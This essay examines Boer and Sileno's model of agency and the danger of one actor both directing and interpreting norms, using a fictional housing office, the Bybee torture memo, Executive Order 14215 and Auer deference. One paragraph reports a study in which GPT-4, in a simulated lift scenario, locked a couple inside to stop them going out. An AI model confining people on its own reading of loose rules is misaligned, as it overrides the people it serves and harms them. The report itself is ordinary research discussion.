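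Finally, a commitment can become a new norm, but it has to fit with existing norms, which already contain earlier decisions. After winning a few such cases, the head of the housing office may want to stop arguing about staircases and ask the council for a bylaw letting the office close any flat with only one wooden staircase, without a hearing. If the council agrees, the office's commitment becomes a norm. But if a national statute gives tenants a right to be heard before they lose their home, the bylaw has to leave room for a hearing, because the council cannot repeal that statute.

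Boer and Sileno hedge this last step, writing that earlier decisions "plausibly" constrain the attempt to make new norms and that "supposedly different power-holders" made those decisions. If the council had written all the earlier norms itself and could repeal them by a simple majority, those norms would delay it by only a few weeks. The constraint is serious only when whoever wants the new norm can't change some of the existing ones. Kelsen's hierarchy of norms is one way to arrange that, but it has to be added to the model.

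Ulysses managed something similar on his own. He ordered his sailors to ignore his later orders, and he could not repeal that decision from the mast because they had stopped responding to him. Without that order, the rope would have been useless, since he could have told them to untie it.

If the council passes a new bylaw, inspectors begin looking for wooden staircases, and the loop starts again. Waldron's sequence differs mainly in that it ends when officials enforce the court's order. In the loop, a ruling on one flat affects what the office can do next and may prompt a new rule. In Mill Street, the head of the housing office can decide to seek a closure but needs a finding from the tribunal, which has no say over which flats the office pursues. Boer and Sileno worry that this arrangement fails through a "short-circuit" when the actor who sets the commitments also interprets.

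### Two senses of "interpret"

The definition of interpretative power covers interpreting observations, as when an engineer looks at a staircase and concludes that it would burn quickly. But courts also interpret norms. The landlord and the housing office might agree with the engineer about how the staircase would behave in a fire and still disagree about whether the flat is "unsafe", because the landlord thinks the word means worse than average and the office thinks it means capable of killing someone. More observation would not settle their disagreement. Porter's case was a dispute of this kind, about what "operating" a phone meant rather than what Porter had been doing with it.

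The loop needs both senses. Its second step puts a norm in a new context, which requires a tribunal to decide both what the norm means for the case and what the case is like. The definition mentions only deciding what the case is like, so the reader has to infer that the tribunal also interprets the norm.

Sileno's other work has a better vocabulary for the difference. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, define normware as computational artefacts that specify norms. A file that lists who may open which documents on a company's computers would be an example. They mean "norm" in two senses, the normative and the normal, so normware includes shared expectations as well as rules. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, then divides what normware specifies into behaviour, qualification and expectation. Qualification settles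 what counts as what. If the housing office put its rules into software, they might include one of each:

- The office may close an unsafe dwelling (behaviour).
- A dwelling whose only exit is a wooden staircase counts as unsafe (qualification).
- Wooden staircases burn faster than concrete ones (expectation).

An engineer can help with the expectation, but legal disputes are often about qualifications. Sileno points out that law writes some of these down, as when a statute defines its own terms, but doubts that anyone could write them all down. People bring different knowledge, purposes and preferences to a case, so they qualify it differently, and no artefact can permanently fix the meaning of a socially important term. If Sileno is right, a council cannot make the tribunal unnecessary by writing a longer definition of "unsafe".

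Even if the original definition treated the text of the bylaw as one more thing to observe, it would not distinguish the tribunal's reading from anyone else's. The tribunal and the landlord both read the word "unsafe", consider how people use it, and form a belief about what it means. As in Porter's case, a court's reading differs because it binds people, which in the model's terms takes declarative power. This is another reason to prefer the 2026 mapping, which gives the judiciary both declarative and interpretative power.

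### Who declares institutional facts

Courts share declarative power with the executive. Land registries record who owns a house, immigration offices grant citizenship, and licensing authorities revoke licences. Executive officials produce most of the institutional facts that people meet in everyday life, and courts consider only the few that someone contests. In many cities the housing office, rather than a tribunal, would declare the flat in Mill Street unsafe, and the landlord would have to appeal to challenge the decision.

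Representative assemblies also declare facts. Sileno's thesis defence includes the Act of Abjuration of 1581, in which the rebellious Dutch provinces declared that the King of Spain "has forfeited" his hereditary right to rule them. They worded this as a finding about something that had already happened, as a court might. Sileno uses the Act to illustrate a refusal to be subject to someone else's power, but it also shows an assembly exercising declarative power.

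The king did not agree, and the Dutch fought for decades over the point. COHUBICOL explains that a declaration takes effect only if people collectively accept, or at least acquiesce in, the institutional facts around it. The definition of declarative power omits this condition and describes an actor turning a belief into a fact as if the actor could do so alone.

Boer and Sileno could reply to the problem of the registries that they match each function to the branch where it is concentrated, which allows for exceptions. They could go further and say that a registrar who decides a doubtful claim to a house is doing judicial work, whoever pays the registrar's salary. That would fit the idea of a design pattern. But if any official who declares a fact counts as judicial for that purpose, no constitution could be a counterexample to the mapping, and the mapping is no longer a discovery about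 legislatures, executives and courts. The remaining claim is that different actors should perform certain functions, which applies to a registry as much as to a state.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Boer and Sileno predict that, if they have identified the right functions, the same functions should appear in any agency, however it is built, and they offer the three branches as an example. Their argument is conceptual, with no formal proof or experiment, and its strength depends on how surprising the resemblance between the functions and the branches is.

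The model's history makes it less surprising that it yields the three branches. Sileno and colleagues began with Hohfeld's legal positions because they wanted to describe institutions in which people don't always comply. They noticed that a computer model needed people's motives as well as their legal roles, since a sale that looks normal may be money laundering, for example. They then drew an analogy between the relation of two legal parties and the relation of an agent to its environment, which Sileno calls a kind of "contract for living". A model of agency built by analogy with law is likely to resemble law, whether or not agents in general do.

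Sileno draws the opposite conclusion, that law already contains a theory of mind. Lawyers have spent centuries working out what to ask about people's conduct, such as what they wanted, knew and could have done, so legal categories may well be a good guide to how agents reason. Both explanations could be true to some extent. We could distinguish them by checking whether the same functions appear in a description of agency developed without drawing on law.

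One such description divides an agent into goals, the capacity to implement them, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. Different people can supply these parts. For example, a homeowner who wants a bigger kitchen may hire a surveyor to find out which walls hold the house up, an architect to draw up a plan, and a builder to carry it out. In Boer and Sileno's model, goals correspond roughly to commitments, implementation to affordances, and awareness to expectations and susceptibilities together. The model has no separate element for planning, which the agent does using the other elements.

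The overlap is encouraging for C, E, A and S. But the four-part division includes nothing like norms or institutional facts, and without those a legislature has nothing to do and a court has little to do beyond finding things out. The homeowner, surveyor, architect and builder work well as a distributed agent without any branches. Agency alone therefore probably does not produce the three branches. They appear once a collective needs commitments and beliefs that outlast the people who formed them and that bind others, and many collectives need those only in part.

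Researchers have made some pieces of the model precise. In 2015, Sileno and colleagues were still working on a preliminary proof of concept. Their planned agents could not modify their own scripts, so the design could not represent an agent turning a commitment into a new norm for itself. Marino and colleagues treat powers, duties and abilities much more precisely. They represent a process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as actions happen, and attach a policy that switches powers and duties on and off. A designer can then check every state the process can reach for illegitimate abilities and ungrounded duties.

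However, their framework does not include commitments or beliefs, and it does not address the claim about the branches. For simplicity, they also assume a policy in which any conflicts between rules have already been resolved. Sileno's 2016 method for comparing legal norms with what organisations actually do starts from a similar point. Someone interprets the norms before writing the model of them, and Sileno leaves the choice of a final interpretation to argument. In Mill Street, a designer using either method would have to know before starting whether a wooden staircase makes a flat unsafe.

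## The argument against one actor both directing and interpreting

Boer and Sileno write that there is a short-circuit if one actor holds both directive and interpretative power, because "interpretation could be forced to enable this actor's commitments" when it ought to respect the commitments already settled in norms. They would therefore object to the head of the housing office deciding whether a wooden staircase makes the top flat at 14 Mill Street unsafe, even though the head knows the building and could decide in an afternoon.

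The words "could be" limit the claim. An honest head of office might read the bylaw exactly as a tribunal would, and the office might then comply with it, but the bylaw would no longer be what holds the office back.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Norms leave some cases open. In an open case, competent readers who agree on the facts can still reasonably disagree about what the norm requires.
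2. The reading chosen in an open case decides which actions are available.
3. The director has a stake in the reading.
4. When the director is also the interpreter, nothing independent corrects the reading.

The conclusion is that norms stop constraining the director in open cases. They still constrain the director in clear cases, so a head of office who used a bylaw about dwellings to close a bakery would be breaking the bylaw, not interpreting it.

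The argument also assumes that having a stake in the outcome tends to influence an actor's interpretation. A referee can want the home team to win and still call the match fairly, so a stake alone is little evidence of bias. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly a stake affects people's interpretations.

The least controversial premise is that a reading decides which actions are available, though this has exceptions. If the flat also has no running water and another bylaw lets the office close it for that, nobody needs to settle what "unsafe" means. And if the office is willing to lock the flat without any legal basis, a separate tribunal's reading won't stop it. The argument concerns officials who want legal cover for what they do, which probably describes most officials most of the time.

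### Precise rules

One remedy is to write more specific rules. If the council replaced "unsafe" with "having a wooden staircase as its only exit", the head of the office would have much less to interpret.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules usually work this way. His 1958 example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. Ordinary cars fall within the rule's "core", while doubtful cases, such as roller skates, fall within its "penumbra". Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the American legal realists, who he thought had exaggerated the law's uncertainty by concentrating on difficult appeals. At least one realist, Karl Llewellyn, had admitted that litigated cases are a skewed sample, as untypical of disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is of normal life. Open cases may therefore be a small share of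 a housing office's work. The argument requires only that some exist, but the damage a short-circuit can do depends on how many there are.

Lon Fuller replied that even the core cases depend on more than the rule's words. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. The staircase bylaw would raise a similar problem. One landlord might bolt a metal ladder outside a window and call it a second exit. Another might have a wooden staircase with sprinklers on every landing, so that closing the flat would follow the wording but make nobody safer. If Fuller is right, someone who both directs and interprets has discretion in every case. The argument holds even if he is wrong, because that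 person would still have discretion in the cases within Hart's penumbra.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the written principles that AI developers use to guide their models. In one example, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The prompt described a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, and the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them from going out. When told later that time had passed, it released them under the same laws because it judged that holding them longer would do more harm than good. Asimov's laws are loosely worded, though, so the example proves little about carefully drafted rules.

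Their larger, more informative test used 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They rewrote ambiguous rules and, separately, told a panel of interpreters which method of interpretation to follow. Each change made the panel agree significantly more often. Better drafting can reduce the number of open cases, although He and colleagues hold that new situations will always produce some. They also point out that legislators can have good reasons for vague wording, since it helps them reach agreement and lets a rule adapt to circumstances they didn't foresee.

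### Good faith and wishful thinking

The head of the housing office may have no selfish motive. It seems strange to suspect someone who wants to prevent fire deaths of bending a fire-safety bylaw.

Adam Smith argued in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people entrusted with the great interests of the state may, "even without any corrupt views", imagine that those interests require them to sacrifice a private person's rights. A sincere official may even be more dangerous than a bribed one, who knows that his interpretation is wrong and may stop when someone is watching.

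The 2018 version of Boer and Sileno's chapter describes a parallel in individuals, whose desires can shape their beliefs through wishful thinking, denial of evidence and tunnel vision. For example, a tenant who is woken by a smoke alarm and badly wants to go back to sleep might decide that the neighbour is making toast, which is wishful thinking. Explaining away a smell of burning plastic after that would be denial of evidence.

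Desires have a proper role in perception, however. In the model, an agent's commitments direct what it monitors, so a tenant who wants to avoid fires should listen for alarms. The fault begins when that desire also determines how the tenant interprets the alarm. Similarly, the housing office's aims may determine which buildings its inspectors visit, but not what they conclude there.

The institutional case is worse than the tenant's because a mistake is harder to detect and correct. If the tenant is wrong about the toast, the hall will soon get hot. But if the head of the office wrongly takes "unsafe" to mean "less safe than average", no physical event will reveal the mistake. Someone has to complain, and the complaint has to reach a person with the power to change the decision.

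A stake does not have to involve money. In 2016, as the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* recounts, the US Supreme Court held that a judge should have stepped aside from the case of a man for whom he had recommended the death penalty as a prosecutor. A judge in that position has already taken a public view of what the defendant deserves. Similarly, a head of office who orders a closure has already taken a public view of it before ruling on whether it was lawful.

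### Reputation

Even a biased director may hesitate to adopt a self-serving reading, because landlords, voters and colleagues will remember it. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where the early rounds have no referees and players call the balls on their own side in or out. Each player has a reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate with bad calls. Vermeule considers the arrangement fragile because self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on and fewer points remain in which to retaliate.

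Mill Street lacks even this protection, because the landlord never gets to make a call against the office. Reputation also works best when a bad call is obvious. In an open case, both readings are by definition reasonable, so an observer can't tell from a single decision whether the office favoured itself. People would start to talk if the office resolved fifty doubtful cases in a row in its own favour, but by then fifty households might have moved out.

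Reputation can restrain people in power much more effectively when the public can see what they decide. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, some delegates worried that legislators who set their own salaries would pay themselves too much, but Vermeule recounts that Roger Sherman feared they would pay themselves too little. Sherman's point applies only partly to the housing office, because voters understand a salary figure more easily than a disputed definition of "unsafe".

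### The director's knowledge of purpose

Fuller's truck example seems to support letting the director interpret. If nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose, perhaps the people who carry out the policy should interpret it, since they know best what it is for. Rousseau made a similar argument on behalf of lawmakers.

But the head of the housing office didn't make the bylaw, and may confuse the office's purpose with the council's. Some councillors may have voted for it to prevent fires, and others only because the word "unsafe" seemed narrow enough to keep most families in their homes. A head of office committed to preventing fires is poorly placed to give enough weight to keeping families housed. On Fuller's view, as Schauer explains it, a law's purpose is what a reasonable person would take a reasonable law to serve, rather than what its drafters had in mind, so landlords and tenants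 can argue about it just as well as officials can.

The office knows how fires spread and can present this knowledge to the tribunal as evidence, but it may not be able to convey all of it. An inspector who has visited a thousand flats may sense that a building is dangerous without being able to explain why. Vermeule argues more generally that people with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about it, so choosing an impartial judge often means choosing a less informed one. This is a real drawback of separation, but it doesn't show that an expert with a stake will interpret the norm correctly.

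### Who is left to correct the reading

Even without a tribunal, the head of the office may still have to deal with newspapers, an election, a sceptical deputy or an appeal. James Landis defended American agencies that both prosecute and judge. In a passage Vermeule quotes, he wrote that combining the two functions "does not imply the absence of all checks", only the absence of the traditional one.

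The strength of this reply depends on what the check can do. If an appeal court can substitute its own reading, the head of the office does not have the final say on interpretation, and some separation between directing and interpreting remains. An election can remove the head, but it does not settle for a landlord what "unsafe" meant last March. The deputy can argue against the head's reading but cannot overrule it. The premise that nothing independent corrects the reading is therefore true by definition when the director has the last word, and otherwise a matter of degree.

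Boer and Sileno explain why the correction should come from someone else. Drawing on work by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, they note that people arguing for a claim tend to collect only supporting evidence, but are good at spotting weak arguments made by others. A trial uses both tendencies. Boer and Sileno infer that the person evaluating an argument should not have exactly the same reasons available as the person who made it. A tribunal that saw only the office's file would probably overlook the same things the office did.

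Judges also need protection from the executive, even when judging is a separate job. According to Smith, judging first became a separate job because rulers were too busy to do it. The Roman consul had political affairs to attend to, so a praetor heard cases in his place. But Smith argued that the executive should not be able to remove a judge on a whim, and that a judge's salary should not depend on the executive's goodwill.

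### Illustrative numbers

Suppose the housing office wants to close 100 flats. Under the bylaw, 40 closures are clearly lawful, 40 are clearly unlawful, and 20 are unclear. An independent reader allows half of the unclear cases, for a total of 50 closures.

If the head of the office does the interpreting, always respects clear cases, and decides every open one in the office's favour, the total rises to 60. The ten extra closures are the whole effect of the short-circuit as Boer and Sileno describe it. If the head allowed only 15 of the open cases, the total would be 55.

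The total grows further if past readings affect later ones. Last year the office closed a flat because of its wooden staircase. This year it wants to close one with a concrete staircase and a wooden landing, and it argues that the two are much the same. Suppose that in each round of decisions a quarter of the remaining clearly unlawful closures become arguable in this way, and that the office allows them all.

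| | Clearly lawful | Open or arguable | Clearly unlawful | Closures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Combined actor, at first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Combined actor, after one round | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Combined actor, after two rounds | 40 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

After *n* rounds, the combined actor allows 100 − 40 × 0.75ⁿ closures, which approaches 100. The total grows only because of the assumption that clearly unlawful cases keep becoming arguable. Without that assumption, it stays at 60 however long the office interprets for itself. The director's stake explains the first ten extra closures and why the office then takes advantage of each newly arguable case.

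The same process could also affect an independent reader. If a quarter of the clearly unlawful cases became arguable each round and the reader still allowed half of the arguable ones, the total allowed would rise from 50 to 55 after one round and 58.75 after two. But landlords can cite earlier decisions too. If clearly lawful closures also became arguable at the same rate, the independent reader's total would stay at 50, because the gains and losses would cancel. The combined actor's total would still reach 70 after one round, since it decides every arguable case in its own favour.

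Boer and Sileno's sentence doesn't cover clear cases becoming arguable, and the rate of a quarter is invented. The drift could be slower or stop. Lawyers usually expect precedent to narrow the range of acceptable readings, and a council that noticed the office closing flats over wooden landings could amend the bylaw. The totals also don't measure harm. Some of the ten extra flats might be firetraps, and closing them could save lives even though an independent reader would not have allowed it.

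### Neighbouring principles

Lawyers have an old maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that nobody should be judge in their own case. Vermeule traces it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. Even Hobbes accepted it, and thought that anyone who stood to gain profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory had taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe".

The maxim concerns a judge's stake in a particular case, whereas the short-circuit concerns a standing arrangement of powers. A tribunal member who owns 14 Mill Street shouldn't hear the case, but the tribunal still has no directive power and a substitute can sit. If the head of the housing office rules on closures, the problem remains even if the head has never met the landlord, because any successor will have the same aims. Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, quotes a distinction between impartiality, which is a tribunal's approach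 to the cases before it, and independence, which is the structure that secures impartiality. The maxim is mainly about impartiality, and the short-circuit argument is about structure. The two overlap when a body judges cases that it brings itself, as the London physicians' college did in Bonham's Case of 1610.

Accountants have a related practice called separation of duties. In *Patterns of Integrity*, Szabo describes how a large business has different people authorise transactions, record them and keep custody of assets. If the warehouse reports a delivery and nobody reports a payment, the accounts department knows something may be wrong. Szabo calls this strategy "required conspiracy", because fraud takes at least two people. He treats the separation of powers as another example of this pattern.

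The accountant's method, however, relies on records that ought to match, such as the number of boxes shipped and the number paid for. Two honest readers of the word "unsafe" may disagree, so a mismatch between the office and the tribunal is not a sign of fraud. The short-circuit also doesn't require anyone to hide anything, since the head of the office could publish a self-serving reading on the city's website and act on it openly.

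A law-maker that interprets its own law holds both regulatory and interpretative power. If the council decided what its own bylaw meant, it could leave "unsafe" vague and define it only after a landlord had bought the building. That would be unfair even if the council had no interest in closing any particular flat. The head of the housing office poses the opposite problem, having no part in writing the bylaw but a strong interest in closures. An agency that writes rules, brings cases and decides them has both problems.

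### When impartiality costs too much

Vermeule calls the maxim against judging one's own case a misleading half-truth. American public law constantly departs from it. Legislators set their own pay and often draw their own districts, judges decide cases about judges' salaries, and many agencies rule on cases they have brought under rules they have written. In his view, showing that an official would be judging their own case is never enough to reject an arrangement. One must also ask whether any alternative would avoid the problem and, if so, what drawbacks it would have.

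Sometimes no actor can decide the limits of a power without judging its own case. If a court has the final say on the limits of its power, the court judges itself, and if the legislature has the final say, the legislature judges itself. Landis added that judges also have biases, often formed in an earlier era, so moving decisions from an agency to a court may only replace one bias with another.

This reply weakens the short-circuit argument less than it weakens the maxim. A tribunal might overstate its own jurisdiction or dislike landlords, but it doesn't choose which flats to close, so its biases needn't follow the office's plans. A tribunal that sympathised with landlords might allow only 4 of the 20 open closures, and one that sympathised with the office might allow 16. Both would make mistakes by the standard of an even-handed reader, but the office could not count on winning every time.

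Vermeule's point about the drawbacks of a neutral judge applies more directly. Besides money and expertise, these drawbacks involve the independence of institutions and what he calls their energy. Each house of Congress judges its members' qualifications, for instance, because an outside judge could use that power to control it. Self-interest can also lead officials to do useful work that a neutral body would neglect. In Mill Street, the office has a reason to look for dangerous staircases, whereas a tribunal waits for someone to bring a case.

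Delay may be the largest drawback. If a hearing takes a month, tenants spend another month above a hazard in each of the 50 flats that an independent reader would allow the office to close. In return, the occupants of ten other flats keep homes that the office would have closed by reading the bylaw in its own favour. Which matters more depends on how often such flats burn and how hard it is to find another home. Szabo similarly recommends separation when abuse would do substantially more harm than an occasional failure to act.

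Vermeule suggests looking for protections that leave the decision with the interested party. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members but requires a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a bare majority to remove its opponents. For Mill Street, a council could let the head of the office both direct and interpret for a week. The office could close a flat at once on its own reading of the bylaw, but the closure would lapse after seven days unless the tribunal confirmed it.

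## Officials who interpret the rules that bind them

Few governments would give the head of a housing office the last word on whether the office's own closures were lawful, but milder combinations are common, and they don't all raise the same worry. A president's lawyers may interpret a criminal statute that limits what the president's agents can do. This comes closest to Boer and Sileno's short-circuit. An agency may also interpret its own regulations, or judge people it has charged. American law has well-documented cases of each, and France and Hong Kong show what can happen when a legislature keeps the power to interpret law for itself.

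### The meaning of "severe pain"

The Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the US Justice Department, advises the President and federal agencies on what the law allows. In 2002 the White House asked it how far interrogators abroad could legally go. A federal statute makes torture outside the United States a crime and defines it as an official's act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in custody, but it does not define "severe".

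Jay Bybee, who headed the office, replied to the President's counsel on 1 August. In *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, Bybee (2002) first consulted dictionaries, which suggested that severe pain is pain that is hard to endure. He then found the phrase "severe pain" in other federal statutes, on health benefits. Those laws define a medical emergency by symptoms, including severe pain, that would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm without prompt treatment. Bybee conceded that they addressed "a substantially different subject", but still inferred that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain that accompanies organ failure, impairment of bodily function or death.

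The health laws treat severe pain as one possible sign that an organ is in danger, but it doesn't follow that pain must endanger an organ to be severe. When a dentist drills into a live nerve without anaesthetic, for example, the pain is severe but no organ is in danger.

Bybee also read "specifically intended" narrowly, to mean that inflicting severe pain had to be the interrogator's precise objective. In theory, an interrogator who knew that such pain would follow but wanted only information would not be guilty, though Bybee added that a jury would probably infer the intent anyway. Under his reading, mental suffering had to be lasting, such as for months or years, and come from one of the causes the statute lists.

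The memo's last two parts went beyond interpreting the statute. Bybee argued that prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally infringe the President's authority to conduct war, and that necessity or self-defence might justify methods that violated the statute. Boer and Sileno state the short-circuit argument for cases that a norm leaves open. It probably understates the danger, because an interpreter who can also rule that a higher norm overrides a lower one may free the director from the lower norm even where it clearly applies.

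In *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), issued the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel told the CIA's acting general counsel that a plan for questioning Abu Zubaydah would not violate the statute. The plan included waterboarding and putting insects in a confinement box with him. The office's reading of the statute decided which actions were available to the CIA.

No court reviewed that reading before the CIA acted on it. Newspapers obtained the Bybee memo in June 2004, and the Justice Department announced its withdrawal the same month. In December, the Office of Legal Counsel replaced it with *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), which rejected the comparison with organ failure and dropped the discussion of war powers and defences as unnecessary. In a footnote, however, the office stated that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of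 detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would be different under the new standards. In January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama barred interrogators from relying on the department's interrogation opinions from the previous administration.

The episode fits all four premises of the argument, with one complication. The lawyers who interpreted the statute did not run the interrogations, so the two roles were formally separate. But both offices answered to the same President, so the separation achieved little. The same would be true if a council moved the power to interpret "unsafe" from the head of the housing office to the head's own legal adviser.

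There are also reasons not to make too much of the 2002 memo. The office's own lawyers were among those who questioned its analysis, so professional standards inside the executive helped correct it, though late. And because people know about the memo through scandal, this one case shows that an executive can read a statute in this way, but not how often executives do.

### A controlling interpretation

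In early 2003, the senior lawyers of the armed services objected in writing when a Pentagon working group relied on similar arguments. The question of how far officials may depart from the President's view of the law became more pressing on 18 February 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025).

Section 7 of Executive Order 14215 makes the opinions of the President and the Attorney General on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, without authorisation from the President or written authorisation from the Attorney General. Most of the order concerns independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress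 designed to be partly independent of the White House. But NAFSA's *Executive Order 14215 of February 18, 2025 Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* points out that the wording of section 7 could apply to all agencies. Ordinary departments already treated the Attorney General's opinions as binding, so the section changes most for the independent agencies.

Suppose a statute tells a commission to inspect chemical plants "regularly". The commission's lawyers think this means every year, but the President wants it to mean every ten years. Under section 7 of the order, the President can settle the matter for the executive branch, and the commission's lawyers may not argue otherwise in court on behalf of the United States. Section 5 tells the budget director to adjust independent agencies' spending to advance the President's priorities, which may include forbidding particular activities where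 the law permits. Few legal texts put the power to direct and the power to interpret so close together. The White House could stop the money for yearly inspections and also supply the reading under which stopping it is lawful.

The order's first section gives the case for this arrangement. The Constitution vests the executive power in the President, who needs subordinates but remains answerable to voters for what they do. Unsupervised commissioners are not answerable in that way, and they hinder "a unified and coherent execution of Federal law". If two agencies regulate a factory under the same statute, its owner has good reason to want them to interpret it the same way.

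Uniformity is a reason to have a single final interpreter, but that interpreter need not also set policy. A court can also provide a single reading, though more slowly. Accountability is a better argument for giving one actor both roles. Choosing between one year and ten is partly a choice about how much risk to accept, and voters can remove a president more easily than a commissioner. However, they can hold a president accountable only for readings they know about. Section 7 does not require anyone to publish the controlling opinions, and the 2002 memo stayed secret for almost two years.

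The main objection is that the order weakens disagreement within the executive. A sceptical deputy in the housing office could still argue with the head in private but could not tell the tribunal that the head had misread the bylaw. Another objection is that the President has a personal stake in certain laws. Section 3 extends White House review of regulations to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law against presidential candidates, among others. A president who settles what that law means is interpreting the rules of a contest in which they or their party competes.

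The Democratic Party's national committees sued over section 7's effect on the FEC. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding no concrete and imminent prospect that the White House would impose a legal interpretation on the commission. The judge therefore did not decide whether the White House could lawfully do so. The executive order lasts until a president revokes it or a court sets it aside.

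Section 8 of the order preserves the authority that statutes grant to agencies and their heads, and the order does not bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* (2024) no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If the President orders yearly inspections and a plant owner objects, the owner can get an independent reading in court. If the President orders one inspection a decade, the owner has no reason to sue, and people who live near the plant may have trouble showing a court that the missing inspections have injured them. The premise that nothing independent corrects the director's reading therefore holds better when the executive declines to act or acts in secret than when it acts against someone.

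### Rules whose authors interpret them

An agency that interprets its own regulations has both the power to regulate and the power to interpret. In 1942 the Office of Price Administration, a wartime agency, forbade sellers to charge more than they had charged that March. Seminole Rock & Sand had delivered crushed rock that month at one price and had contracted to deliver more at a higher one. The company wanted to charge the higher price, but the agency counted only prices for rock delivered in March. In 1945 the Supreme Court sided with the agency, holding that an agency's reading of its own regulation controls unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

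*The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (Walters 2019) recounts that the agency had issued a bulletin containing the words "actually delivered" at the same time as the rule, so it had not invented its reading for the lawsuit. But the Court's formula also covered agencies that had said nothing in advance, and the justices restated it without dissent in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), which gave Auer deference its name. Under the doctrine, a judge who prefers another reading must still accept the agency's if it is reasonable. In practice, judges accepted agencies' readings less often than the formula implies. Two studies that Walters cites found that agencies won about three-quarters of such cases in the lower courts.

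John Manning, a law professor, had predicted in 1996 that this deference would reward agencies for writing vague rules. When Congress writes a vague statute, some other body fills the gap, so Congress has a reason to be clear about whatever it cares about. An agency that writes a vague regulation can fill the gap itself. Amending a regulation to make it clearer also takes much longer than issuing guidance on what it means. To amend one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments, which took ten agencies between 244 and 761 days on average, whereas it can issue guidance within days. On Manning's account, an agency could save effort by leaving a hard question open and answering it later in whatever way suited it. Justice Antonin Scalia took up the argument in several opinions.

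Walters illustrates the attraction of interpreting one's own rules with a Department of Education rule that let schools provide separate restrooms for each sex as long as the facilities were comparable. The rule did not mention transgender students. Years later the department issued a letter telling schools to treat transgender students according to their gender identity, and a federal appeals court deferred to it. The Trump administration then withdrew the guidance. Because the rule was silent, the department could choose an interpretation later, but there is no sign that the drafters intended this, and successors who wanted the opposite policy could do the same.

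The Supreme Court reconsidered the doctrine in a case about veterans' benefits. James Kisor, who had fought in Vietnam, applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs found that he did not have post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2006 it accepted that he did, but paid him only from that year. Its own rule allowed earlier payment if "relevant" service records had come to light, and Kisor had found two that confirmed he had been in a particular battle. The department replied that nobody had disputed the battle, so the records weren't relevant to the original refusal. Kisor thought records were relevant if they bore on any part of his claim. The department had written the rule it was interpreting, and it would have to pay for up to 24 more years if it lost. An appeals court found neither reading unreasonable and deferred to the department.

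In the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the justices kept the doctrine but restricted it. A judge may now defer only if:

- the regulation is still ambiguous after the judge has used every ordinary tool of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- the reading is the agency's official position;
- it draws on the agency's expertise;
- it reflects fair and considered judgment, which rules out a convenient position that the agency adopted for a lawsuit or one that takes people by surprise.

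The last condition addresses the worry that an agency has a stake in how its rule is read. The agency may still interpret the rule, but it loses deference when the timing suggests that it chose the reading in order to win. Kisor's case went back to the appeals court, which ruled against him again in 2021, this time on its own reading of "relevant". The court independently reached the same answer as the agency, and so, as with Porter and the phone, the government's stake in a reading did not make it wrong.

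Kisor had also argued that one branch should not both make law and interpret it. Justice Elena Kagan, writing on this point for only four of the nine justices, answered that judges keep the final say over what a regulation means, and that agencies have mixed these functions since the beginning of the republic. The first answer is stronger because it means judges can correct the agency, while the long history of the practice doesn't show that it is a good one.

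### Counting vague words

Kagan and the three justices who joined her on this point also rejected Manning's prediction, writing that "scarcely an anecdote" supported it. They argued that agencies have stronger reasons to be clear than to be vague. People comply more readily with rules they understand, regulated companies press for precision, and a vague rule lets the next administration reinterpret it. Sunstein and Vermeule had made a similar case in *The Unbearable Rightness of Auer* (2017), calling Manning's argument about incentives empirically unfounded. They thought his followers had identified the likely direction of an effect without considering its size.

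Walters tested whether trends in the vagueness of federal rules changed after the *Auer* decision in 1997. He scored 1,218 rules from 1982 to 2016, about 19 million words in all, on four measures of vagueness. Each rule was "economically significant", which generally means an effect of at least $100 million a year. His design, an interrupted time series, uses the trend before the decision to predict what would have happened without it.

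| Measure | What raises a rule's score | Change in trend after 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | Words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "feasible" | Not significant |
| Laxity | More words like "may" and "should", fewer like "must" and "shall" | Significant fall |
| Cognitive complexity | Language that marks doubt, contrast or cause | Not significant |
| Polysemy | Broad categories, such as "food" where "orange" was possible | Not significant |

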